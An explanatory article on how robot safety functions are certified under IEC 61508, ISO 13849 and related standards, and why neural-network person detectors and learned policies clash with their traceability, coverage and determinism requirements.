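# Certifying machine-learned components within robot safety functions

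## What is a robot safety function, and what does certifying one involve?

A safety function protects against a specific hazardous event by bringing a machine to a safe state, in which the hazard is under control, or keeping it there. For an industrial robot, the event is usually the arm striking or crushing somebody, and the safe state is a standstill. Robot makers build these functions to international standards, chiefly IEC 61508, the basic standard for safety-related electronics and software in all industries, and ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machinery. Both standards rely on parts with known failure rates and on software that people write to a specification. But robots increasingly move and perceive using models that engineers fit to data, and how such models could be used in safety functions is far from settled.

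The definition comes from IEC 61508. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, repeats it. IEC 61508 also defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on safety functions working correctly. For example, a switch that cuts the motor power when somebody opens a fence's gate is part of functional safety because it has to operate at the right moment. The fixed fence also protects people, but it isn't part of functional safety because it doesn't have to operate.

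### A protective stop, piece by piece

A robot arm might load parts inside a fenced cell with one open side. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams, guards the opening. When a person breaks a beam, the robot has to stop. Engineers call this a protective stop to distinguish it from an emergency stop, which someone triggers by pressing a button.

Siemens, which sells the parts, divides such chains into detecting, evaluating and reacting. Here the light curtain detects. A safety controller, a programmable logic controller (PLC) built for the purpose, evaluates the curtain's signal. Two contactors, which are heavy electrically operated switches, react by cutting the power to the motors. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers, shows the same chain in its handbook on ISO 13849, ending at the main contacts of the contactors. The motors are not part of the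 chain as long as the machine is harmless without power. If gravity can pull an arm down once the power is off, the brake that holds it has to meet functional safety requirements too.

Time matters as much as the switching itself, because the person keeps walking while the robot slows down. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the rule from the standard ISO 13855 for the minimum distance S between curtain and hazard:

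S = K · T + C

K is the approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. T is the total time from the broken beam to standstill. C allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain responds, and equals 8(d − 14) mm for a curtain that detects objects d mm wide. If T is half a second and the curtain detects objects 30 mm wide, the distance is 1,600 × 0.5 + 8 × 16 = 928 mm. If the robot took longer to stop, the curtain would have to be farther away, even if every component worked perfectly.

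### Random and systematic failures

Parts of this chain can fail in two ways. The first is random hardware failure, which comes from physical degradation or disturbance. For example, a contactor can weld shut after long use, or a transistor in the curtain's receiver can short. Nobody can predict when a particular contactor will weld, but its maker can test a batch and count the switching cycles until a tenth have failed. An engineer derives a mean time to dangerous failure from that count, the share of failures that are dangerous, and the expected number of cycles per year.

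The chain's structure can make it more dependable than a single part. With two contactors in series, either can cut the power if the other welds. If the controller also monitors their positions, it can detect the weld and block the next start. ISO 13849 grades such structures in categories (B and 1 to 4). Its calculation combines the category with the quality of the parts, the share of dangerous faults that self-tests catch, and the protection against a single cause, such as overheating, disabling both channels. According to IFA, a single channel without self-tests can reach at most the middle of the scale under the standard's simplified method, however good its parts.

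A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design or manufacture, and only a change to these removes it. Suppose a programmer writes a condition the wrong way round, so that the controller ignores the curtain whenever the robot is in set-up mode. Every copy of the program has the fault from the first day. The controller fails every time somebody steps in during set-up, and only then, and a second identical controller running the same program fails at the same moment. Counting failures across a batch works for contactors, but here it would mostly measure how often people use set-up mode.

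The standards therefore assign a rate to random failures and address systematic ones by requiring a disciplined development process, which becomes stricter as the required level rises. This discipline measurably reduces software errors but doesn't eliminate them. IFA's handbook cites estimates of about 25 errors per thousand lines in ordinary programs, two or three per thousand in well-written ones, and fewer than one per ten thousand lines in the Space Shuttle's software. It also states that error-free software does not exist.

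### The two scales

IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4, to grade how dependable a safety function must be. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL), from a to e, with e the most demanding. Each level corresponds to a range of the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH, written PFHD in ISO 13849). A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect. IFA matches the two scales as follows:

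| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | no equivalent |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Machinery standards do not use SIL 4. The highest failure rate that still counts as PL e is just under 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That is one in about ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running for one robot. A fleet of a thousand robots running around the clock would have one roughly every 14 months. For a failure to injure someone, a person must also walk in before anyone discovers it.

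The level a function needs depends on the risk. ISO 13849 offers a decision tree based on whether the likely injury heals, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If an arm can kill, an operator steps in more than once every 15 minutes, and the arm moves too fast to dodge, the tree gives PL e. If the operator has a realistic chance of avoiding the arm, it gives PL d. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of the standard's first part, treats the tree as guidance for cases where no standard for the particular machine sets the level.

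Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which takes precedence over the general ones. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 revision with the 2011 edition and finds that the revision has more detailed functional safety requirements, links to the current ISO 13849-1, and a longer list of exclusions. Household robots, medical robots and service robots that deal with the public are outside its scope, so the makers of many of the robots that rely most on learned models cannot look up their requirements there.

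### Adding up an emergency stop

Siemens has published a worked example of an emergency stop that uses one of its safety PLCs, and Ding and colleagues quote its figures as a benchmark for a humanoid robot. The function's dangerous failure rate is the sum of the rates of its parts, because a dangerous failure in any part defeats the function. The emergency-stop button contributes 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Evaluation contributes 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, of which 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ comes from the processor and its safe communication, 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ from the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ from the output module. The two contactors contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹.

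0.906 × 10⁻⁹ + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The published total is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹; the difference is due to rounding. This is slightly below the lower edge of the PL e band, but the function is still rated PL e because that is the highest level for machinery. IEC 62061, the machinery standard derived from IEC 61508, models the parts differently. It gives the same contactors a value five times as high, 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, which raises the total by more than half, to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. The function then reaches SIL 3, which is equivalent to PL e.

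For the light-curtain stop, a machine builder would replace the button's figure with the curtain's. A detector with 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would bring the total to about 5.06 × 10⁻⁷ and lower the function to PL d. Better contactors would not raise it back, because the total can never be smaller than the detector's own figure.

The result also depends on how the builder defines the function. In an example from IFA, a guard door stops five drives, but only two of them can hurt a person standing at that door. Counting all five may push the total out of the required band. The handbook recommends including only the two dangerous drives in the function's definition, even though the door still stops all five.

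The calculation covers only random hardware failures. The 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ for evaluation would be the same if the PLC program ignored the button. A performance level therefore also requires evidence of how the software was developed.

### From safety requirement to certificate

Software development for a safety function begins with a safety requirements specification. For the protective stop, it would state that a broken beam must cut motor power within a given time, that the power must stay off when the beam clears, and that only a deliberate reset from outside the cell permits a restart. It would also state the required performance level and what happens after a power cut or a detected fault. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 explicitly requires this document, while the 2015 edition had only the underlying idea.

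The next steps form what engineers call the V-model. On the way down, the team derives a software specification from the safety requirement, designs the system and then each module, and writes the code. One module might compare the curtain's two output signals and order a stop if they disagree for too long. On the way up, the team tests that module alone with conflicting signals, then tests the modules together, and finally validates the whole program against the software specification. At each step, somebody verifies the result against the step before. This process lets an assessor trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, or a requirement to its test.

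Two groups usually share this work. The maker of the curtain or the PLC writes the embedded software inside the device, often under the more demanding rules of IEC 61508. The machine builder writes the application program that links the devices, generally in a restricted graphical language that makes mistakes less likely.

Who checks the result depends on the product and the law. IFA advises that someone outside the project review the specification. Panel Builder US's *Pilz*, a trade-press summary of the recent revisions, lists levels of independence for software verification and validation among the changes to IEC 62061. Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, the maker of a safety controller may assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which give the product a presumption of conformity. The maker can also have a notified body, an officially authorised assessor, examine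 the type. Makers of electronic safety components generally obtain certificates, which spare customers from analysing the inside of each device.

In such a certificate, the assessor attests only that a particular version of a device meets the named standards up to the stated level, if the customer uses it as the manual prescribes. For example, TÜV SÜD (2022), another German assessor, lists a family of safety relays by type, part number and version, and gives each a PFHD value, a category, a PL and a SIL. The February 2022 revision raises the version number by 0.1 for a new type plate. Certificates for the curtain, the PLC and the contactors do not cover the protective stop as a whole. The machine builder still has to define the function, add the rates, place the curtain at the right distance and validate the finished cell.

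### Where learned components come in

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters, which are adjustable numbers fitted to data. Most are neural networks, which are long calculations with thousands to billions of parameters. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. For movement, it may instead reward successful attempts in a simulator. During inference, the robot runs the trained network on new sensor data, normally with the parameters frozen. A learned policy turns observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into robot motions. Learned perception turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "person at 2 m". Neither wears out the way a contactor does, so the failure-rate arithmetic does not apply. Nobody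 writes down their behaviour in advance either; the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes such functions as driven less by specification than by observation of data.

How much this matters depends on where the component is used. In the fenced cell, a learned policy could take over task control, deciding how the arm picks up parts, while the curtain, the PLC and the contactors stay as they are. The contactors cut the power whatever motion the network commands, so the sum above still holds. The policy still affects safety because it influences how fast the arm is moving when the stop comes, so the builder has to size the stopping distance for the worst case.

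A learned component can also be part of the safety function. If a camera and a trained person detector replace the light curtain, the network performs the detection step. When it misses a person, the safety function fails to protect them. The V-model therefore requires a specification of what the network must recognise. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469, distinguishes this use of AI from the use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

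The remaining place is a function that suspends another safety function, which is easier to overlook because it looks like a production convenience. Pallets have to pass through the opening as well as people, so many cells mute the curtain, switching it off briefly while material goes through. Suppose a learned classifier decides whether the approaching object is a pallet. If it mistakes a person for a pallet, the robot keeps moving even though the curtain, the PLC and the contactors all work correctly. ISO 13849 lists muting among the safety functions, and a network that controls it needs the same scrutiny as one that replaces the curtain.

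## Why do learned components clash with traceability and determinism?

Suppose a mobile robot has to detect a person within 3 m and stop. An engineer can meet this requirement with a laser scanner and conventional code, or with a camera and a neural network. An assessor can trace the requirement to a line of the conventional code and then to a test. The assessor can also test the network, but cannot trace the requirement to a specific part of it.

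### One requirement, two implementations

A laser scanner measures distances in several hundred directions by timing reflected light. It cannot recognise people, so the engineer first defines "person" in terms of those distances. The software specification might require the robot to stop if four neighbouring beams measure less than 3.0 m in two successive scans. One line of code compares each distance with 3.0, another counts neighbouring beams, and another counts scans. A tester then places a leg-sized cylinder at 2.9 m. If the robot drives on, the engineer can trace the failure to a specific line, such as a comparison written the wrong way round, and correct it without changing the rest.

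The neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and the same code could run a pallet detector. Its millions of parameters make it a person detector, and nobody can point to the ones that stand for "person". The engineer conveys what "person" means through the training images, the boxes that annotators draw around people, and the loss function, which scores the network's outputs during training. In ISO/IEC TR 5469, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, these choices take the place of a formal specification. That leaves no individual statements to which anyone could trace a behaviour.

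Training images can leave a lot unspecified. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) studied person detection for robots on solar construction sites. They fine-tuned a detector on 200 public photographs and tested it on 200 simulated scenes, keeping the places, cameras and lighting fixed while changing the figures. The detector found 54.6% of the standing figures. When the same figures were posed as in real site images, such as kneeling or bending, the detection rate fell by about 17 percentage points. Crouching people also look smaller, but a gap of 18 to 25 points remained in a subset of figures matched for height. Even swapping one set of standing figures for another changed the detection rate by about 17 points.

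Kneeling and bent workers make up only about 2% of the people retained in the team's image library, apparently in part because an automatic filter discards people whose joints it cannot locate precisely. A detector trained on that library could fail to recognize kneeling workers as people, even though nobody decided that it should. The cause could be a setting in a data-preparation script, which a review of the detector's code would not find.

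Some newer detectors accept the name of the object as an input, but this does not necessarily restore the link to the written requirement, because a synonym can change the result. In an example from *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), such a detector drew the same box around the same person for the prompts "person" and "human", with confidence scores of 0.199 and 0.087 respectively. The threshold was 0.10, so only "person" produced a detection.

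Some traceability remains with learned components. The annex to TR 5469 treats tracing between requirements, architecture and test plans as applicable to AI. An engineer can still link "detect a person within 3 m" to a set of pictures of kneeling workers and a required score on them. But a failed test shows only that the detector misses kneeling workers, not what to correct. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, similarly notes that with AI it can be hard to identify a missing use case or explain why the system behaved as it did.

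### Repairs that do not stay in place

The missing specification is the first of five verification problems in clause 9.2 of TR 5469. The others are inseparable behaviour, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift.

Because the detector's behaviours are inseparable, repairing one can affect the others. In conventional safety software, engineers normally design the measures against different hazards so that they do not interfere, and test each one separately. In a network, training on extra pictures of kneeling workers changes parameters that the network also uses to detect everybody else.

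*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. All three failed in simulated low light. Further training on milder darkness raised recall, the share of people found, by 0.06 to 0.19 at the darkest level, which the training had left out. But the gain did not carry over to real night images, and the training made the detectors worse under other conditions. How much worse depended on the type of network. After retraining a detector to handle one hazard, the engineer therefore has to repeat the tests for every other hazard.

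### Why code coverage says little

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they have exercised. IEC 61508 lists 100% coverage of each among its testing techniques. These figures are informative for the scanner program because, if no test has presented only three neighbouring beams, the report shows the untested branch.

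A typical network has hardly any branches, so one picture, even a completely black one, runs practically every multiplication. A single test can therefore bring statement coverage close to 100%. TR 5469 still regards coverage measures as applicable to the software libraries and the code that describes the model, but notes that they are less expressive there. It explains that the structure of conventional software corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, while most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence.

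Researchers have looked inside the network for other ways to measure test coverage. Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, counts how many of the network's units have exceeded a set output during testing. Neural Coverage, introduced in 2023, measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this newer measure can fall when tests are added. Suppose two tests drive a unit to +10 and −10, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests. The measure's inventors had proposed ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide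 when to stop.

The older threshold counts cannot fall in this way. However, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments in which network coverage measures did not correlate significantly with performance or robustness to attack. High coverage may also mean only that the test pictures share the biases of the training pictures. If both sets lack kneeling workers, the gap will not show up in the coverage figure.

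### Three meanings of determinism

Hsu (2026) writes in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing robot safety frameworks were designed for deterministic systems in controlled environments. "Deterministic" can refer to at least three properties: repeatability (the same input gives the same output), bounded execution time, and stability (nearby inputs give similar outputs). Learned components can be repeatable and have bounded execution time.

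A network with frozen parameters is a fixed calculation, so in principle it is repeatable. Some learned policies draw random numbers to generate a motion, but an engineer can fix those numbers too. Results can still vary because of rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, and their libraries set the order according to the chip and the size of the calculation, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) adds two causes: software that selects its algorithm by automatic tuning, and atomic operations, in which parallel threads update a shared total in no fixed order.

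The resulting differences are usually tiny. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on one Raspberry Pi through two software back-ends. The outputs differed for all 1,000 images, agreeing on average in about 15 of 23 binary digits, but no label changed. A detector's decision could still flip if its score is very close to the threshold. Converting the network to 8-bit integers made the outputs identical across both back-ends and four different boards. Repeatability is therefore an engineering problem with known solutions, but the engineer has to check the particular chip, because some x86 processors clip intermediate sums and break this property.

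Execution time is often easier to bound for a network than for a program full of loops, because a network of fixed size does the same multiplications for every image. TR 5469 lists worst-case execution time analysis as applicable to AI. Whether a GPU and its operating system stay within the bound has to be established separately.

Stability is usually the main difficulty. The scanner program is also unstable at one point, since it stops the robot at 2.99 m and lets it drive at 3.01 m. But the engineer knows where that threshold is, can test both sides of it, and can move it to 3.3 m to leave a margin. A detector also applies a threshold to its confidence score, but that score depends on perhaps a million pixel values, so nobody can say in advance which images lie close to the threshold.

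### How small a change is enough?

Object detectors commonly lose a visible object from one video frame to the next because a slight change in light, blur, size or occlusion pushes the detection's confidence below the threshold. *Albireo* (2026) calls this "detector flicker" and keeps reporting the object for up to two missed frames. Extending this to five or eight frames made accuracy worse because outdated boxes persisted.

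*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured a related effect in drone video, where a network labels every pixel. About 30% of pixels changed label between consecutive sampled frames. Camera motion explained only part of this, because about 26% of physical points still changed label when the researchers matched them across frames.

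Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested models that answer questions about images. In one model, shifting the picture changed the answer at least once for about 17% of images. With rotation, scaling, cropping and text overlays included, the share was 37.6%. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable. Shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, so the changes were not simply a loss of accuracy. The questions were difficult, with 61.7% answered correctly on the original pictures, and a dedicated person detector may well do better. In *ContextShift* (2026), moving an object within the picture reduced the number of detections by 9.3% on average across five detectors. Rotating or shrinking the object did more harm, mostly by causing more missed detections.

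Learned policies are most sensitive to the camera's position. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), one policy succeeded in 68.2% of 1,000 simulated tasks with the original camera, but in only 36.0% when the camera change was a quarter of its full size. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared 80 matched pairs of household tasks with the policy's randomness fixed. A medium change in camera orientation turned 21 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes, while the largest change turned 18 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six policies had an average success rate of 58% under camera changes but mostly coped well with changes in lighting.

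*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) reports that random disturbances did not affect a road-scene detector at low strengths and degraded it only slightly at higher ones, while deliberately crafted changes reduced its performance steadily as they grew stronger. This unevenness makes the behaviour hard to predict. The algorithm is deterministic, as TR 5469 notes, but its outputs seem probabilistic because nobody can predict them for every state of a complex environment.

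### A systematic failure that looks statistical

When a frozen network misses a kneeling worker, the cause lies in its training data or design, and every copy of the network misses the worker in the same picture. This is a systematic failure, like a reversed condition in a controller's program, and the IET guide describes the quality and completeness of data as a potentially significant source of such failures. Test results are percentages that look like the failure rates of contactors, but the chance comes from which pictures are selected for the test. A miss rate of 12.5% means that one test picture in eight showed something the network cannot handle.

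Treating that percentage as a random failure rate can produce implausibly good figures, because misses in consecutive frames are not independent. A worker who kneels for ten frames presents nearly the same picture each time. Agarwal and colleagues' detector missed 12.5% of the people in its validation photographs. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing somebody in ten consecutive frames would be 0.125¹⁰, or about one in a billion. Flicker shows that the misses are not perfectly correlated either, so the true figure lies somewhere between one in a billion and 12.5%, and an engineer can't work out where from the test percentage alone.

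A second network may not help much. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani cut the simulated light to 4.5%, roughly a dim dusk, recall fell to zero for all three types of detector on both of their data sets. Retraining from different random starting points did not change this. On 300 real night images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. The failure was also silent, because a detector that misses everyone in a frame produces the same output as it would for an empty frame.

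A percentage from testing also applies only to the mix of situations in the test, and drift changes that mix. TR 5469 gives seasonal change and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as examples. It also describes a model that uses distance measurements to determine how close an operator may come. If someone later increases the machine's speed, the safe distance grows, but the model keeps using the old one. A conventional design also has to be recalculated, but its formula explicitly includes the stopping time, so an engineer who changes the speed can see what else must change.

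### Is the clash overstated?

Certified sensors are not perfect either. A scanner's readings scatter, dark clothing reflects less light, and sensor standards allow for such limits. Conventional software can't be tested completely, and according to the IET guide, nobody can prove an algorithm free of errors unless it is fairly simple. On this view, a network is another imperfect detector, and the standards already allow for imperfect detectors.

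Learned components can be repeatable and have bounded execution time, and a measured detection rate is not in itself a reason to reject one. Some networks can even be tested more completely than most conventional programs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes networks with so few possible inputs that a computer can run all of them, compare each output with a formal definition of the right answer, and correct the remaining errors. A network that detects people in camera images cannot be checked this way, because there is no formal definition of what a person looks like and there are too many possible images. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has almost three million digits.

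Assurance of conventional software combines testing with review, in which people read the code, trace it to the requirements and reason about untested cases. The IET guide adds that conventional software behaves predictably across a known range of inputs, which makes up for incomplete testing. The maker of a scanner can name the few physical quantities that matter, such as distance and reflectivity, measure at several points and expect similar behaviour in between.

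The comparison with sensors fails because a detector can perform very differently at similar levels of image contrast. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated smoke and dust that reduced contrast almost equally, to 0.0475 and 0.0489 respectively. One detector found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust. An assessor could accept a measured rate for each condition, but could not have derived the rate in dust from the rate in smoke and a contrast reading.

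## How do IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 treat artificial intelligence in software?

The current software part of IEC 61508, published in 2010, names artificial intelligence in one technique, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", and advises against using that technique at SIL 2 and above. This entry does not ban machine learning, although people often quote it as a ban, but many of the other techniques in the same tables are difficult to apply to a trained network. The machinery standards ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 have no such entry, and for complex software they often refer the developer to IEC 61508.

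### How the technique tables work

IEC 61508-3 has tables of techniques for each phase of software development, from the requirements specification to later modification. Each row gives a technique and its grade at each SIL: highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation either way, or not recommended. The grades usually become stricter as the SIL rises. For example, tests that run 100% of a program's statements are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2, while 100% branch coverage becomes highly recommended only at SIL 3. Letters after a row number mark alternatives the developer can choose from.

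A developer can omit a highly recommended technique, or use one that is not recommended, but has to give reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree. The reasons have to refer to Annex C of the standard, which lists the properties that the techniques should achieve. For software architecture, these include correctness with respect to the requirements, predictable behaviour, and a design that people can verify and test. A developer who replaces a technique therefore has to show what else achieves the same property.

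The tables also support a developer's claimed failure rate. Developers generally cannot calculate the probability of systematic failures, but IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of part 1 for the standard's third edition, allows them to treat the target rate as achieved if the safety function meets all the requirements. A person detector that fails to meet many of these requirements cannot rely on this rule, however reliable its processor is.

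### What the entry on artificial intelligence covers

The entry is row 5 of the software architecture table, with no recommendation at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 lists it under the same name and refers to IEC 61508-7, which describes AI-based systems that forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance while the equipment is running. The rules in these systems may come directly from the specification. The entry dates from the first edition in the late 1990s, when industrial AI often meant expert systems built from hand-written rules.

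IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. If two sensors on a robot's joint disagree about its position, a conventional safety function stops the arm. An AI fault corrector might instead use the motor current to work out which sensor is right, and let the arm continue. If it chose the wrong one, the arm would keep moving based on a false position.

The row does not cover a person detector, because it does not correct faults in the robot and, if its parameters are frozen, its behaviour does not change during operation.

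The misreading is understandable, because this is the only row with "artificial intelligence" in its name and summaries easily omit "fault correction". The next row, "dynamic reconfiguration", has the same grades and concerns systems that rearrange themselves while running, which suggests that the committee mainly wanted to avoid behaviour that changes in operation. In its comment on that row, the annex to TR 5469 distinguishes a robot that adjusts its own weights as it learns from regular updates under a managed process. There is still a reasonable argument for the broad reading, since a committee that distrusted AI in a supporting role would hardly have accepted it as the main means of detecting people. By contrast, the railway software standard EN 50716 has a row for artificial intelligence and machine learning as a whole, and its draft amendment of April 2026, *Railway Applications*,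 adds guidance without changing the recommendations.

The narrow reading doesn't amount to permission, because software in a SIL 2 function still has to satisfy the other rows. "Not recommended" doesn't completely rule out the joint-sensor corrector either. Its developer could restrict it to a few corrections, test each one exhaustively, and argue that its behaviour is predictable, but the assessor would have to accept that argument. The argument would be much harder to make for a large network working on camera images.

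### The tables applied to a neural network

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables and distinguishes elements that are independent of the use case from those that depend on it. In a person detector, the independent part is the runtime code, such as libraries in CUDA C++, the language for programming Nvidia's graphics processors. The dependent part is the trained model. The annex's interpretations differ accordingly:

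| Technique | Runtime code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed maximum cycle time | Applies | Applies |
| Tracing system requirements to software requirements | Applies as for other software | Difficult where nobody can define all the cases |
| Coding standards and language subsets | Apply | Very difficult to apply |
| Limit on module size | Applies | Needs a limit on parameters, nodes or layers |
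| Diverse redundancy | Applies | Also needs different training data |
| Probabilistic testing | Applies | Needs a target probability and a specified test set |
| Formal verification | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole system |

The annex's example of requirement tracing is detecting all pedestrians on a road. The developer would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. The annex mentions that IEC 61496, the standard for protective sensors such as light curtains, avoids this by allowing a developer to break person detection down into measurable functions. A certain number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. This could work for a network that estimates distances, because a tester can compare each estimate with the true distance, but it helps much less with a network that has to recognise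 people.

In the architecture table, diversity needs the most reinterpretation. The annex calls for diversity in the training data as well as in the algorithms, because networks trained on the same pictures can share the same gaps. The only technique it rejects outright is stateless design, which limits how much a program's behaviour depends on its own past. That seems too broad, since a frozen detector that processes each image separately retains nothing from the previous one. The rejection makes more sense for networks that carry information from frame to frame.

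The table on programming languages and tools treats training and inference separately. TensorFlow, a common package for training, is ordinary off-the-shelf software, and according to the annex, it is difficult to require certified tools for training. The annex describes TensorRT, which converts a trained model into a runtime engine, as certified. At most, a certificate for the converter supports the claim that the engine reproduces the model correctly. If the trained model misses kneeling workers, the engine will miss them too, even if the conversion is perfect.

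Limits on module size are meant for code that people have to read. For a network, the annex replaces the number of lines with the number of nodes, connections or layers, and states that complexity needs a new definition. It sets no maximum size, so the developer and the assessor would have to agree on one. Even a small network may be hard to understand.

Even the runtime code does not fit every row. According to the annex, the rules against dynamic objects and variables, which a program creates while it runs, sometimes don't suit modern object-oriented programming. But this is an ordinary software problem, and the developer can avoid these features or justify using them.

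The word "applicable" appears in most rows of Annex A of TR 5469, but the annex limits its interpretations to technology class I, meaning technology that existing safety standards can fully cover. TR 5469 puts its examples of camera networks, one in a car and one in a warehouse robot, in class II. A developer of a similar person detector therefore can't cite Annex A as proof that IEC 61508's techniques are sufficient.

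### What the third edition changes

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adds artificial intelligence to its scope. The version of Part 1 that IEC circulated in February 2025 applies to class I software algorithms. It applies to class II algorithms, where additional methods can fill the gaps, only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The third part of that specification was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute. The scope clause does not include class III algorithms, for which no known methods are sufficient.

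The draft of part 3, by contrast, lists all three classes in its scope without a condition. In the copy that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment, a note refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 "for further details", but notes in international standards do not contain requirements. Taken alone, part 3 would therefore apply to class III technology, which by definition cannot satisfy it. But part 3 also requires developers to use it with parts 1 and 2, so the stricter condition in part 1 presumably takes precedence.

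Neither draft adds a set of techniques for training data. IEC says in the foreword to part 3 that the only requirements on the use of AI are the scope's references to external guidance. The annex title "Data driven systems" refers to software that engineers configure with application data, such as the track layout in a railway signalling system, not to software that learns its behaviour from data.

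A note in Part 1 also allows SIL to be used for the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. A computer could therefore have a SIL even if it runs a class III network. The SIL would cover the processor and memory but not the network, which could still fail to detect kneeling workers. A robot maker who sees "SIL 2" on a data sheet has to check whether it refers to the computer or to the complete detection function.

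The new edition grades software techniques by systematic capability (SC) instead of SIL. SC expresses confidence that a system avoids or controls systematic faults. *Desirable properties of software*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, calls the new usage correct because SC is only one aspect of meeting a SIL, and the hardware failure rate is another. A learned component's misses are systematic failures, so a better processor cannot make up for an insufficient SC.

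Final voting on parts 1 to 4 closed on 13 November 2026, when IEC (2026) still listed them as in development. *Standards Development*, a page from the British industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until publication, the 2010 edition and its row on fault correction remain current.

The scope wording above comes from the 2025 draft and may differ in the published text. IEC's summary of the final draft of part 1 still describes a clarification of AI by software technology class, and part 4 defines the three classes. For part 3, IEC no longer lists AI among the significant changes, but it does list new requirements on regression testing and a table that collects the traceability requirements for the whole software life cycle, so traceability remains an obstacle for learned components. In the 2025 draft, the committee kept the original row numbers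 and marked deleted techniques "Not Used", so it will be easy to check what happened to the old AI row once the edition is published.

### Software under the machinery standards

ISO 13849-1:2023 has separate rules for a device's embedded software and the machine builder's application software and distinguishes two kinds of programming language. In a limited variability language, such as ladder logic or function blocks, the programmer combines predefined functions. A full variability language, such as C++, allows almost any program.

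Developers who write application software in a limited variability language can follow a simplified V-model and still reach PL e. If they use a full variability language, the rules for embedded software apply instead. For functions up to PL d, these rules require measures such as modular design, coding standards, code review and functional testing. For PL e, developers generally have to follow IEC 61508-3 at SIL 3.

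A network's runtime code is often written in C++, so the rules for embedded software would apply to it. Those rules contain no measures for training data, labels or learned parameters, so a developer could meet them in full without showing that the network recognises a kneeling person. Functional testing applies to the complete detector, but the standard gives no method for choosing a representative set of test images.

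ISO 13849-1 also has an exception for embedded software that the machine builder can't inspect, such as the firmware of an ordinary PLC. It allows such components in functions up to PL b, or up to PL d when two channels use different technologies. The exception only relaxes the requirements on how the firmware was developed. A builder who combines a laser scanner with a neural-network camera still has to show that the safety function detects people. If the camera can't detect people in darkness, the builder can't count it as a second channel in those conditions.

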